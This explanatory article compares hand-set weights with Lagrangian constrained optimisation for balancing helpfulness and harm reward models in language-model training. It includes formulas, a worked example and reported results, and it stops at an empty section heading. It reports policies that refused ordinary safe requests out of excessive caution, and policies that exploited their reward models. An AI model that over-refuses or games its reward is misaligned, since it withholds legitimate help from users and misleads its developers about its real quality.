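# Constrained optimisation versus hand-set weights for combining reward models

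## Reward models, weighted sums and constraints

Developers often train a language model against more than one score, such as one for how helpful an answer is and another for how much harm it could do. Improving one score can worsen the other, so developers have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. They usually pick a weight for each score by hand and train the model on the weighted sum. In constrained optimisation, they instead set a limit on one of the scores, and an algorithm searches for the weight that keeps the model within it.

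The problem also arises outside safety. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* that developers increasingly train language models against several rewards that a program can check, such as whether a tool call (a request the model sends to other software) is correct and whether it has the right format. But the standard example is still weighing helpfulness against harm, where both scores come from human judgements.

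### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it to imitate human or AI judgements of one quality, usually given as comparisons between answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

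The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The formula makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B))}}$$

The formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being picked when the scores differ by one point and a 95% chance when they differ by three. Equal scores give each answer 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person picked. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.05 when it is 95%.

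Adding ten points to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Comparisons alone therefore do not determine where zero lies, which makes it difficult to set a limit on a score. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) address this in *Safe RLHF* by also collecting a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer. They use the labels to train a cost model, a reward model whose score measures harm. Unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below.

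Raising an answer's score by one point raises by one unit the log-odds that a judge of that quality will prefer it. Points of helpfulness and points of harm therefore measure different things, and any rule for trading one against the other needs an exchange rate that the scores don't provide.

### Training a policy against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and reinforcement learning shifts that distribution towards answers with high scores. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the policy answers prompts from a training set, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser slightly adjusts the policy's parameters, often over thousands of batches or more. One popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers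 to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes answers with positive results more likely. It requires a single number per answer, so multiple scores must be combined at some point.

However, a reward model is an imperfect proxy for human preferences, so pushing its score too far can make real quality worse. This problem, called overoptimisation, is the starting point of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). Bai and colleagues looked for it by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out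 one.

The common brake is the KL penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract from the reward a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

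Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The KL term is zero when the policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a full reply, and the reference model refuses half the time. A policy that refuses nine times in ten has a KL divergence of about 0.37 on that prompt. Lambert explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, while a smaller one lets it move further away to increase reward.

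The penalty's effect varies a lot. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, and their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. They suspected it was unnecessary. Still, $\beta$ is a hand-set weight, and methods that remove the other hand-set weights usually keep it.

### One request, two verdicts

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a thorough, well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is better if judged only on helpfulness, but the refusal is better if judged only on harm. Both judgements are correct, so better reward models would not remove the conflict.

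Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true. A single reward model could learn both from a mixture of the data, and large models did this best. Raising the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the training loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the apparent conflict comes from small models failing to make that distinction, but the conflict over the serial-killer request would remain.

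The same tension showed up in the policies. Early in the project, many of them responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution and told users to seek therapy at the slightest sign of distress. Bai and colleagues put this down to how easy it is to score well on harmlessness, since replying "I can't answer that" to a hostile prompt is probably enough and is easy to learn. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. In effect, that share is one more hand-set weight, applied through the data instead of a formula.

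### The two formulations

With $r$ for the helpfulness score and $c$ for the cost model's score, the weighted sum is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y) - w\,c(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\,c(x,y)\,] \le b$$

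*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a weighted sum with weights fixed in advance as a standard way to combine several rewards. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the constrained problem in the one-line form above.

With a weighted sum, the developer chooses $w$, the amount of helpfulness that one point of harm cancels, and measures how harmful the policy is after training. In the constrained problem, the developer chooses $b$, the threshold for average harm, and the optimisation method has to find the weight that brings average harm to that threshold. A policy is feasible if its average harm is at or below $b$.

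Suppose the full answer to the dangerous request scores 3 on helpfulness and 4 on harm, and the refusal scores 1 and −2. Their totals in the weighted sum are $3-4w$ and $1+2w$. At $w=0.2$ the full answer wins by 2.2 to 1.4, and at $w=0.5$ the refusal wins by 2 to 1. The switch comes at $w=1/3$, but it would come at a different weight for answers with different scores. A developer who picks one weight for all prompts therefore cannot tell from the weight alone which answer will win.

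A developer who sets a threshold does not choose $w$, but must decide how much average harm is acceptable on a scale that few people understand intuitively. The threshold applies to an average over prompts and answers, so it does not limit the harm of any single answer, such as the one to the serial-killer request.

The weight that the method finds for harm is called the Lagrange multiplier, usually written $\lambda$. While the policy's average harm is above the threshold, the method raises $\lambda$, which penalises harmful answers more heavily. When average harm is below the threshold, the method lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. If the policy would respect the threshold without any penalty, $\lambda$ can fall to zero, and the constraint does not reduce the reward the policy can achieve.

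Nothing forces a developer to use only one of the two formulations. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, put hand-set weights on some scores and thresholds on the others. Their training reward is

$$\sum_{k} w_k R_k(x,y) + \sum_{j} \lambda_j R_j(x,y)$$

where the first sum runs over the scores with weights and the second over the scores with thresholds. (They count every score so that higher is better, and subtract its threshold beforehand.) In this formula a multiplier does exactly the job of a weight. The practical difference is that $w_k$ stays where the developer put it, while $\lambda_j$ moves during training in response to how the policy behaves.

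Both formulations select among possible trade-offs. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a chart, with average helpfulness on one axis and average harm on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies for which no other policy is better on one score and at least as good on the other. Along this frontier, more helpfulness always comes with more harm. A weight selects a point on the frontier by the rate at which helpfulness trades against harm there, while a threshold selects one by its level of harm.

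A policy can also fall well short of the frontier. Bai and colleagues contrast a bare refusal with one that explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. The second is more helpful and presumably no more dangerous. Their own models had little chance to learn it, because the crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response in each pair. The data therefore showed what to avoid but not what a really good reply would look like, and changing $w$ or $b$ can't supply that missing information.

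### From queues to language models

The constrained formulation is much older than its use on language models. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions, with states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gave a unified treatment of the case where a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The book has a chapter on controlling the flow and service of a single-server queue, and several other chapters have a section on the Lagrangian approach, the source of the multiplier. Language-model training is simpler in one respect, because the prompt is the state, the whole answer usually counts as one action, and the episode ends there.

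Two papers brought the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in October 2023. To avoid overoptimisation, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained against several reward models at once and used constraints to keep each score within the range where it still tracked real quality. Their method learned the constraint multipliers, which served as the weights. Dai and colleagues wanted helpful answers under a limit on harm, and described their work as the first to combine constrained, safety-focused reinforcement learning with RLHF.

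Three years on, it is still unsettled which approach is better. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that manual weights are sensitive to the scale of the scores and need retuning for each task, and that constrained methods are often hard to optimise and unstable in practice. Limits may feel more natural to set than weights, but that is a weak reason to switch to constrained optimisation.

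The case for constraints depends on whether a threshold can reach the same policies as a hand-set weight, what researchers have proved about the methods that search for the multiplier, how much tuning remains (including choosing the threshold), and where the proofs stop applying. The last question already matters because the cleanest results that Li and colleagues describe assume a policy that can represent any probability distribution over answers, which a neural network can't do.

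## Setting the weights by hand

There is no set rate for trading one reward model's score against another's, so developers guess a weight, train a policy with it, measure how the policy behaves and adjust the weight.

### The tuning loop

Setting weights by hand starts with a list of what the model should be good at. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection puts safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, and these should never give way. Accuracy and instruction-following come next, and helpfulness guides the default behaviour. This ranking settles which objective should win a conflict, but training also requires a numerical weight for each objective.

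Next, the scores need a common scale. One reward model's scores might run from −2 to 2 and another's from 0 to 100, so equal weights would give the second far more influence. The usual remedy is to subtract each model's mean score and divide by the standard deviation of its scores. Meta rescaled the final reward this way for its open Llama 2 chat models (2023), partly to balance it against the KL penalty.

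The developer then trains the same starting model at several weights, keeping everything else fixed. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *GDPO* with one reward for correct answers to maths problems and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights when they compared hand-set weights with their constrained method.

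To compare the resulting policies, the developer scores each quality separately on prompts held out of training. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of answers free of disallowed content and the share of safe requests the model didn't refuse. In the paper's human evaluation, a model trained with human safety labels scored 100% on the first measure and 84.7% on the second, while a model trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%. Which is better depends on how bad a needless refusal is compared with a harmful answer. The paper also reports an F1 score, a kind of average that weights the two measures equally, and the helpfulness-only model scores higher on it, 95.8 to 91.7. Choosing a model by its F1 score therefore also involves a hand-set weight, applied after training instead of during it.

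The chosen weight suits one set of reward models and one training length. Meta trained five successive versions of its chat model as new human comparisons gave it better reward models. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks and found that coverage of the request mattered most for early, weaker checkpoints, while focus gained importance relative to coverage for stronger ones. Training length matters because different scores improve at different times. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, the length reward was nearly at its maximum after about 100 steps, while correctness had dropped and only later recovered. The best weight at step 100 could therefore differ from the best at step 400.

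### What a full grid costs

With three free weights and five values for each, trying every combination takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 training runs. A fourth weight raises that to 625. *Llama 2* reports that one step of reinforcement learning on its 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds and that runs lasted 200 to 400 steps, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. Running 125 of them one after another would take between 95 and 190 days.

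Developers can reduce the number of weight combinations they test by fixing one weight at 1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels out the overall size of the weights. They can also vary the remaining weights one at a time. For three weights with five values each, that takes 13 runs, one for the baseline and four for each weight. Varying one weight at a time misses interactions, such as a length weight that works only when the safety weight is low.

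Shorter runs and smaller models save more. Reflection used short runs with regular human checks to tune what it calls delicate trade-offs. However, the same settings can produce different behaviour in a larger model. When Reflection enlarged the model it trained for alignment from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, the model became more compliant. Needless refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

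It is also possible to predict part of the outcome before training. Under GRPO, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the growth of a behaviour as approximately

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx C\,g\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, $L$ is the log-odds of that share, $g$ is how many standard deviations its reward lies above the alternatives, and $C$ is a constant for the training recipe. Reflection measured $p$ and $g$ on a few dozen groups of answers from the starting model. A related formula for the rewards themselves, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The equation also shows a limit of reweighting. If $p$ is close to zero, even a large reward advantage produces little growth, so developers first have to teach the behaviour through examples.

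### How hand-set weights go wrong

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out that high-variance rewards can dominate a weighted sum even when the weights are meant to give the other rewards real influence. If helpfulness varies by 5 points between answers and safety by 0.5, helpfulness determines almost every comparison under equal weights. On a training chart, the dominant score climbs while the other stays flat or falls.

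Putting scores on the same scale doesn't help when one objective is easier than the others. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. A developer who tried only weights of 0.5 and above might have concluded that the weight didn't matter.

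Bai and colleagues diagnosed their overcautious policies by comparing the policies' scores with those in the human comparison data. The harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of that data, but the helpfulness scores were in the normal range. They concluded that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the reward covered only whether statements had support. One model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, because saying less is the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences.

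Correlated scores cause a less visible problem. Reflection asked people to rate answers on nine attributes, including clarity, tone and coverage, and found a single dominant quality factor that correlated at 0.95 with overall preference. If a developer trained nine reward models on such ratings and added their scores with equal weights, the sum would count much the same impression of quality up to nine times. A separate harm score with the same weight would have little influence. The developer might notice that halving the weight on clarity barely changes the policy, because the other eight scores still reward the same answers. Reflection instead asked one judge model for a single verdict covering all nine attributes.

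The most obvious failure is a model that refuses too much or too little. The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained with human safety data had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in their evaluation. They traced this to the comparison data, in which only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example. Safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to cause the refusals. They fixed the problem by adding a low-ranked refusal for every safe prompt. Developers need to test harmless requests as well, because they can't detect this failure from a safety score alone.

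### Weights under other names

Reinforcement learning maximises an average over prompts. If a share $s$ of the prompts tests safety and the rest test something else, the objective is

$$J = (1-s)\,J_{\text{other}} + s\,J_{\text{safety}}$$

so the share works as a weight even if no answer ever receives two scores. A 5% share gives the safety term one-nineteenth of the weight of everything else. Bai and colleagues used this lever in 2022 when they added helpfulness prompts. They also trained reward models on eleven mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture, just as they were to the loss weight.

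Reflection fixed safety tasks at 5% of its reinforcement learning mixture, with five harmful requests for each harmless one, so harmless safety requests made up less than 1% of the mixture. During this stage, refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%, both in relative terms. Reflection did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratio, though such a high share of harmful requests could be expected to cause both changes. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and needless refusals.

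The share a developer sets may also differ from the share that affects training. A prompt gives GRPO no training signal if all its sampled answers get the same score. As the policy gets better at the safety prompts, fewer of them contribute, so their effective weight falls while their nominal share stays at 5%. Reflection removed safety tasks that its starting model already handled reliably, which slows this loss of weight.

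Individual reward values can also contain implicit weights. For factual questions, Reflection gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. The value for declining sets how heavily wrong answers are penalised relative to unhelpful ones. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average by answering, so answering beats declining only when $p$ is above 0.5. If declining earned 0.8 points, $p$ would have to be above 0.8.

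Length penalties are another example. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tested a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew until it removed the whole reward at 16,000. The model's reasoning became much shorter, but the penalty also discouraged reasoning that some tasks needed, and accuracy on a benchmark fell from 24.6% to 20.9%.

### Rules that are not sums

Meta trained separate reward models for safety, $R_s$, and helpfulness, $R_h$, both with scores between 0 and 1. Instead of adding them, *Llama 2* switches between them:

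$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.9 on helpfulness. With a safety score of 0.14 its reward is 0.14, and with a safety score of 0.16 its reward is 0.9. Helpfulness therefore can't offset a very low safety score, and the developer doesn't need to set an exchange rate between the two. But above the cut-off, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward. Meta reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for the cut-off on its safety test set, which means it missed 45% of the unsafe answers in that set. Developers still have to choose the cut-off, tag the prompts, rescale the result and set the KL penalty. The cut-off resembles a constraint, but it applies to each answer rather than to an average over answers.

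The reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was trained with a simpler switch between reward models. Each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the matching reward model scores the answer. The trade-off between helpfulness and safety then depends on how many prompts each dataset supplies.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards keep the sum but fit its weights to examples. Mu and colleagues split their safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer apologises, criticises the user or complies. A grader model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

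$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The weights were fitted using four generated answers of known rank for each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure penalises any pair in which the better answer scores less than one point above the worse one, so a lead of 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.6 and a lead of 1.2 gets none. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Developers can then check the rankings on held-out examples before any reinforcement learning, and a new reward model requires a quick refit instead of another sweep.

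Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights, which ran in even steps from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content, and then the same weights multiplied by ten. With the larger weights, 98.6% of answers were free of disallowed content, against 94.5% with fitted weights, but the model answered only 87.7% of safe requests, against 93.7%. (These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, as its discussion implies.) Fitting therefore made the model less cautious but did not make it safer. People must also still write the rules, rank the kinds of answer, choose the mixture of prompts and tune the grader's instructions. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune those instructions.

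Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the approach that OpenAI built into GPT-5. It multiplies a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A clearly dangerous answer has $s=0$ and gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and suggests safe alternatives might have $h=0.5$ and the same $s$, for a reward of 0.5. The product therefore rewards the more useful kind of refusal, which the model had not learned from Bai and colleagues' data.

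The paper's stated goal is to be as helpful as possible within the limits of a safety policy, but the formula contains no limit. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation, at $s=0.6$, earns 0.6 and beats the careful refusal. For nonzero scores, taking logarithms turns the product into $\log h + \log s$, a sum with equal weights. Whoever decides that a minor violation scores 0.6 instead of 0.4 is therefore setting the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. OpenAI also has to write a policy for each category of harm and decide how much credit indirect help deserves. In its controlled comparison, the new method made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on other requests. But the two models also differed in their supervised safety examples, so the comparison does not show how much the multiplication contributed.

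A developer can also make one reward depend on another. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this condition, lowering the length weight steadily relaxed the length limit. The developer still has to choose which reward must be satisfied first and, if that reward isn't pass or fail, what score is good enough.

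### Normalising each reward separately

Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total within each group of answers. GDPO, the method that gives Liu and colleagues' paper its title, normalises each reward within the group first and then adds them:

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ across the answers to one prompt. A final step rescales the results across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

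Suppose the policy gives two answers to a prompt, and both weights are 1.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | GRPO result | GDPO, helpfulness | GDPO, safety | GDPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Answer B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

GRPO favours answer A only because helpfulness uses bigger numbers. GDPO scores the answers equally, and a safety weight of 2 would make B win by 0.71 to −0.71. (The GDPO figures leave out the final rescaling.)

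Separate normalisation also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and the first answer fails both. GRPO gives the pair −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer passes one test or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 if the second answer passes both, so passing both tests produces a stronger signal than passing one.

However, standardising the scores discards the size of each gap. If the helpfulness scores had been 2.00 and 2.01, they would still have become −0.71 and 0.71, even if the difference was noise. The formula amounts to a weighted sum with weight $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ changes from prompt to prompt. The exchange rate between helpfulness and safety therefore changes too, without the developer seeing it.

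Liu and colleagues' results mostly favour GDPO. In a test of tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and 80.7% and 76.3% of answers were correctly formatted. Another small model scored 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. With larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate on some maths benchmarks. All these rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles noisy scores for helpfulness and harm. Zhai and colleagues list newer variants that also compute the weights automatically, for example from how much each reward varies.

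### What developers disclose

The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an unusually detailed account of how Reflection scores open-ended conversations. A judge model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and gives one of five verdicts, which Reflection maps to a scale from 0 to 1. Two other graders look for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and withheld content, such as unwarranted refusals. Reflection multiplies the preference score by their penalty factors and subtracts a penalty for length. It set the weight of each fault based on how often the grader's flag agreed with human labels. With the first version, results improved early and then collapsed when the policy learned to exploit the reward model. With the second, they stopped improving early. The third version became the final recipe.

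Other developers put the trade-off into the reward model's training data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA paired safe answers with unsafe ones on harmful prompts, and helpful answers with needless refusals on safe prompts. A single reward model can then learn to penalise both faults, and the balance between the two kinds of pair takes the place of a weight. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this dataset and adds a bonus for short answers of sufficient quality.

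*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes avoiding learned scores by limiting reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check, so that noise from a reward model can't dominate training. That works for code and maths, but a program can't check for harm or helpfulness in open conversation.

Several reports describe length penalties. The penalty in *Rufus-Air* (2026) lowers the score of an overlong answer only if the score is positive. The zero point of such a score is arbitrary, so the set of answers that the penalty affects is partly arbitrary too. In one run described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a response that did no better than its group's average lost up to 0.25 points of reward once it passed 32,768 tokens, and the researchers added another small length term late in training. About 30% of the way through a run on tool use, they introduced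 two penalties for carrying on too long. Developers who add penalties partway through a run are adjusting the weights by hand during training, much as a constrained method does automatically.

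## How a constraint determines a weight

A limit on average harm, together with the reward models, determines the weight that training must give to the harm penalty. If training uses a KL penalty and the policy can represent any probability distribution over answers, a short calculation gives this weight. The calculation also shows when a constraint and a hand-set weight produce the same policy, and what goes wrong without the KL penalty.

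### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

In the constrained problem, the unused room under the threshold is $b - \mathbb{E}[c]$, which is negative for a policy that is too harmful. Multiplying this room by a number $\lambda \ge 0$ and adding it to the objective gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda b$$

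The last term does not depend on the policy, so for a fixed $\lambda$ the best policy maximises the single reward $r-\lambda c$ under the KL penalty. This is the weighted-sum problem with $w=\lambda$.

That problem has an exact solution, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* gives as

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

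Here $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the answer's combined score. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores $\beta$ points higher, the higher-scoring one ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

The formula is correct because, for any one prompt, the objective can be rewritten as

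$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the only optimal policy.

### Finding the right multiplier

Each value of $\lambda$ gives a different policy, and the next step is to find the value that matches the threshold. Putting $\pi_\lambda$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, called the dual function:

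$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)] + \lambda b$$

For a feasible policy, the unused room is zero or more, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as the policy's score, which is its helpfulness minus its KL penalty. Since $g(\lambda)$ is the largest value the Lagrangian can take, no feasible policy can score higher than $g(\lambda)$. Every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the score, and the lowest bound is the most informative.

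The slope of $g$ is the unused room under the threshold:

$$g'(\lambda) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$$

The second derivative of $g$ is the variance of the harm score among the policy's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. A variance is never negative, so $g$ is convex and raising $\lambda$ never increases average harm. If average harm is above the constraint's limit, the slope is negative and the lowest point of $g$ lies at a higher $\lambda$; if it is below the limit, the lowest point lies at a lower $\lambda$, or at zero.

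If the lowest point is at $\lambda>0$, the slope there is zero and average harm equals $b$. The extra term in the Lagrangian is then zero, so the policy's value equals the ceiling and no feasible policy can do better. If the slope is zero or positive at $\lambda=0$, the policy trained without a harm penalty meets the threshold, and the multiplier is zero.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds the lowest point by binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval containing it. Since $g$ depends only on the scores of answers drawn from the reference model, some methods compute the multiplier once, before training.

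Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive the same formulas for several constraints, with one multiplier for each. The multipliers are unique unless some combination of the constrained scores is the same for every answer to a prompt. If two safety models were identical, for example, the total weight on safety would still be determined, but any split of it between them would give the same policy.

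### A worked example

Suppose there is a single prompt, $\beta=1$, and the reference model gives three answers with equal probability.

| Answer | Helpfulness $r$ | Harm $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −1 |
| Cautious | 1 | 0 |
| Full | 2 | 2 |

The developer requires average harm to be at or below 0. Under the formula, the three probabilities are proportional to $e^{\lambda}$, $e^{1}$ and $e^{2-2\lambda}$. The cautious answer adds nothing to average harm, so the average is zero when the refusal's contribution cancels that of the full answer:

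$$e^{\lambda} = 2e^{2-2\lambda} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{2+\ln 2}{3} \approx 0.898$$

The policy then refuses about 38% of the time, gives the cautious answer 42% of the time and the full answer 19%. The next table compares this policy with the policies for other multipliers.

| $\lambda$ | Refusal | Cautious | Full | Average harm | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 1.24 | 1.309 |
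| 0.5 | 23% | 38% | 38% | 0.53 | 0.859 |
| 0.898 | 38% | 42% | 19% | 0 | 0.758 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 36% | 5% | −0.49 | 0.925 |

The dual function is lowest in the row where average harm meets the threshold. Average helpfulness in that row is 0.808 and the KL penalty is 0.051, which leaves 0.758, the same as the ceiling.

The example also shows why the theory requires some policy to have average harm strictly below the threshold. No policy can have average harm below −1, the harm score of the refusal. At a threshold of exactly −1, the only feasible policy always refuses. But the formula gives every answer nonzero probability, so no finite multiplier produces that policy, and a search would keep raising $\lambda$ indefinitely. This is one reason the search in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* has an upper limit on $\lambda$.

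### The multiplier as a price

The multiplier measures what a slightly tighter threshold would cost. Let $V(b)$ be the best value a feasible policy can achieve, counting helpfulness less the KL penalty. Then

$$\frac{dV}{db} = \lambda$$

In the example, lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 should reduce helpfulness by about 0.1 × 0.898, or 0.090. The exact reduction is 0.094, because the weight rises from 0.898 to 0.989 as the threshold falls. The weight is measured in points of helpfulness per point of harm, and economists call it a shadow price.

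A weight near zero means that the developer could tighten the limit with almost no loss of helpfulness. In the example, any threshold of 1.24 or more has a weight of exactly zero, because the policy meets it without a penalty. A high weight means that a small further gain in safety would greatly reduce helpfulness. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) interpret the slope of the Pareto frontier the same way in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They plotted frontiers for eight simulated robot tasks and found that the slope varied between tasks and between limits within one task.

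### Same policies, different instructions

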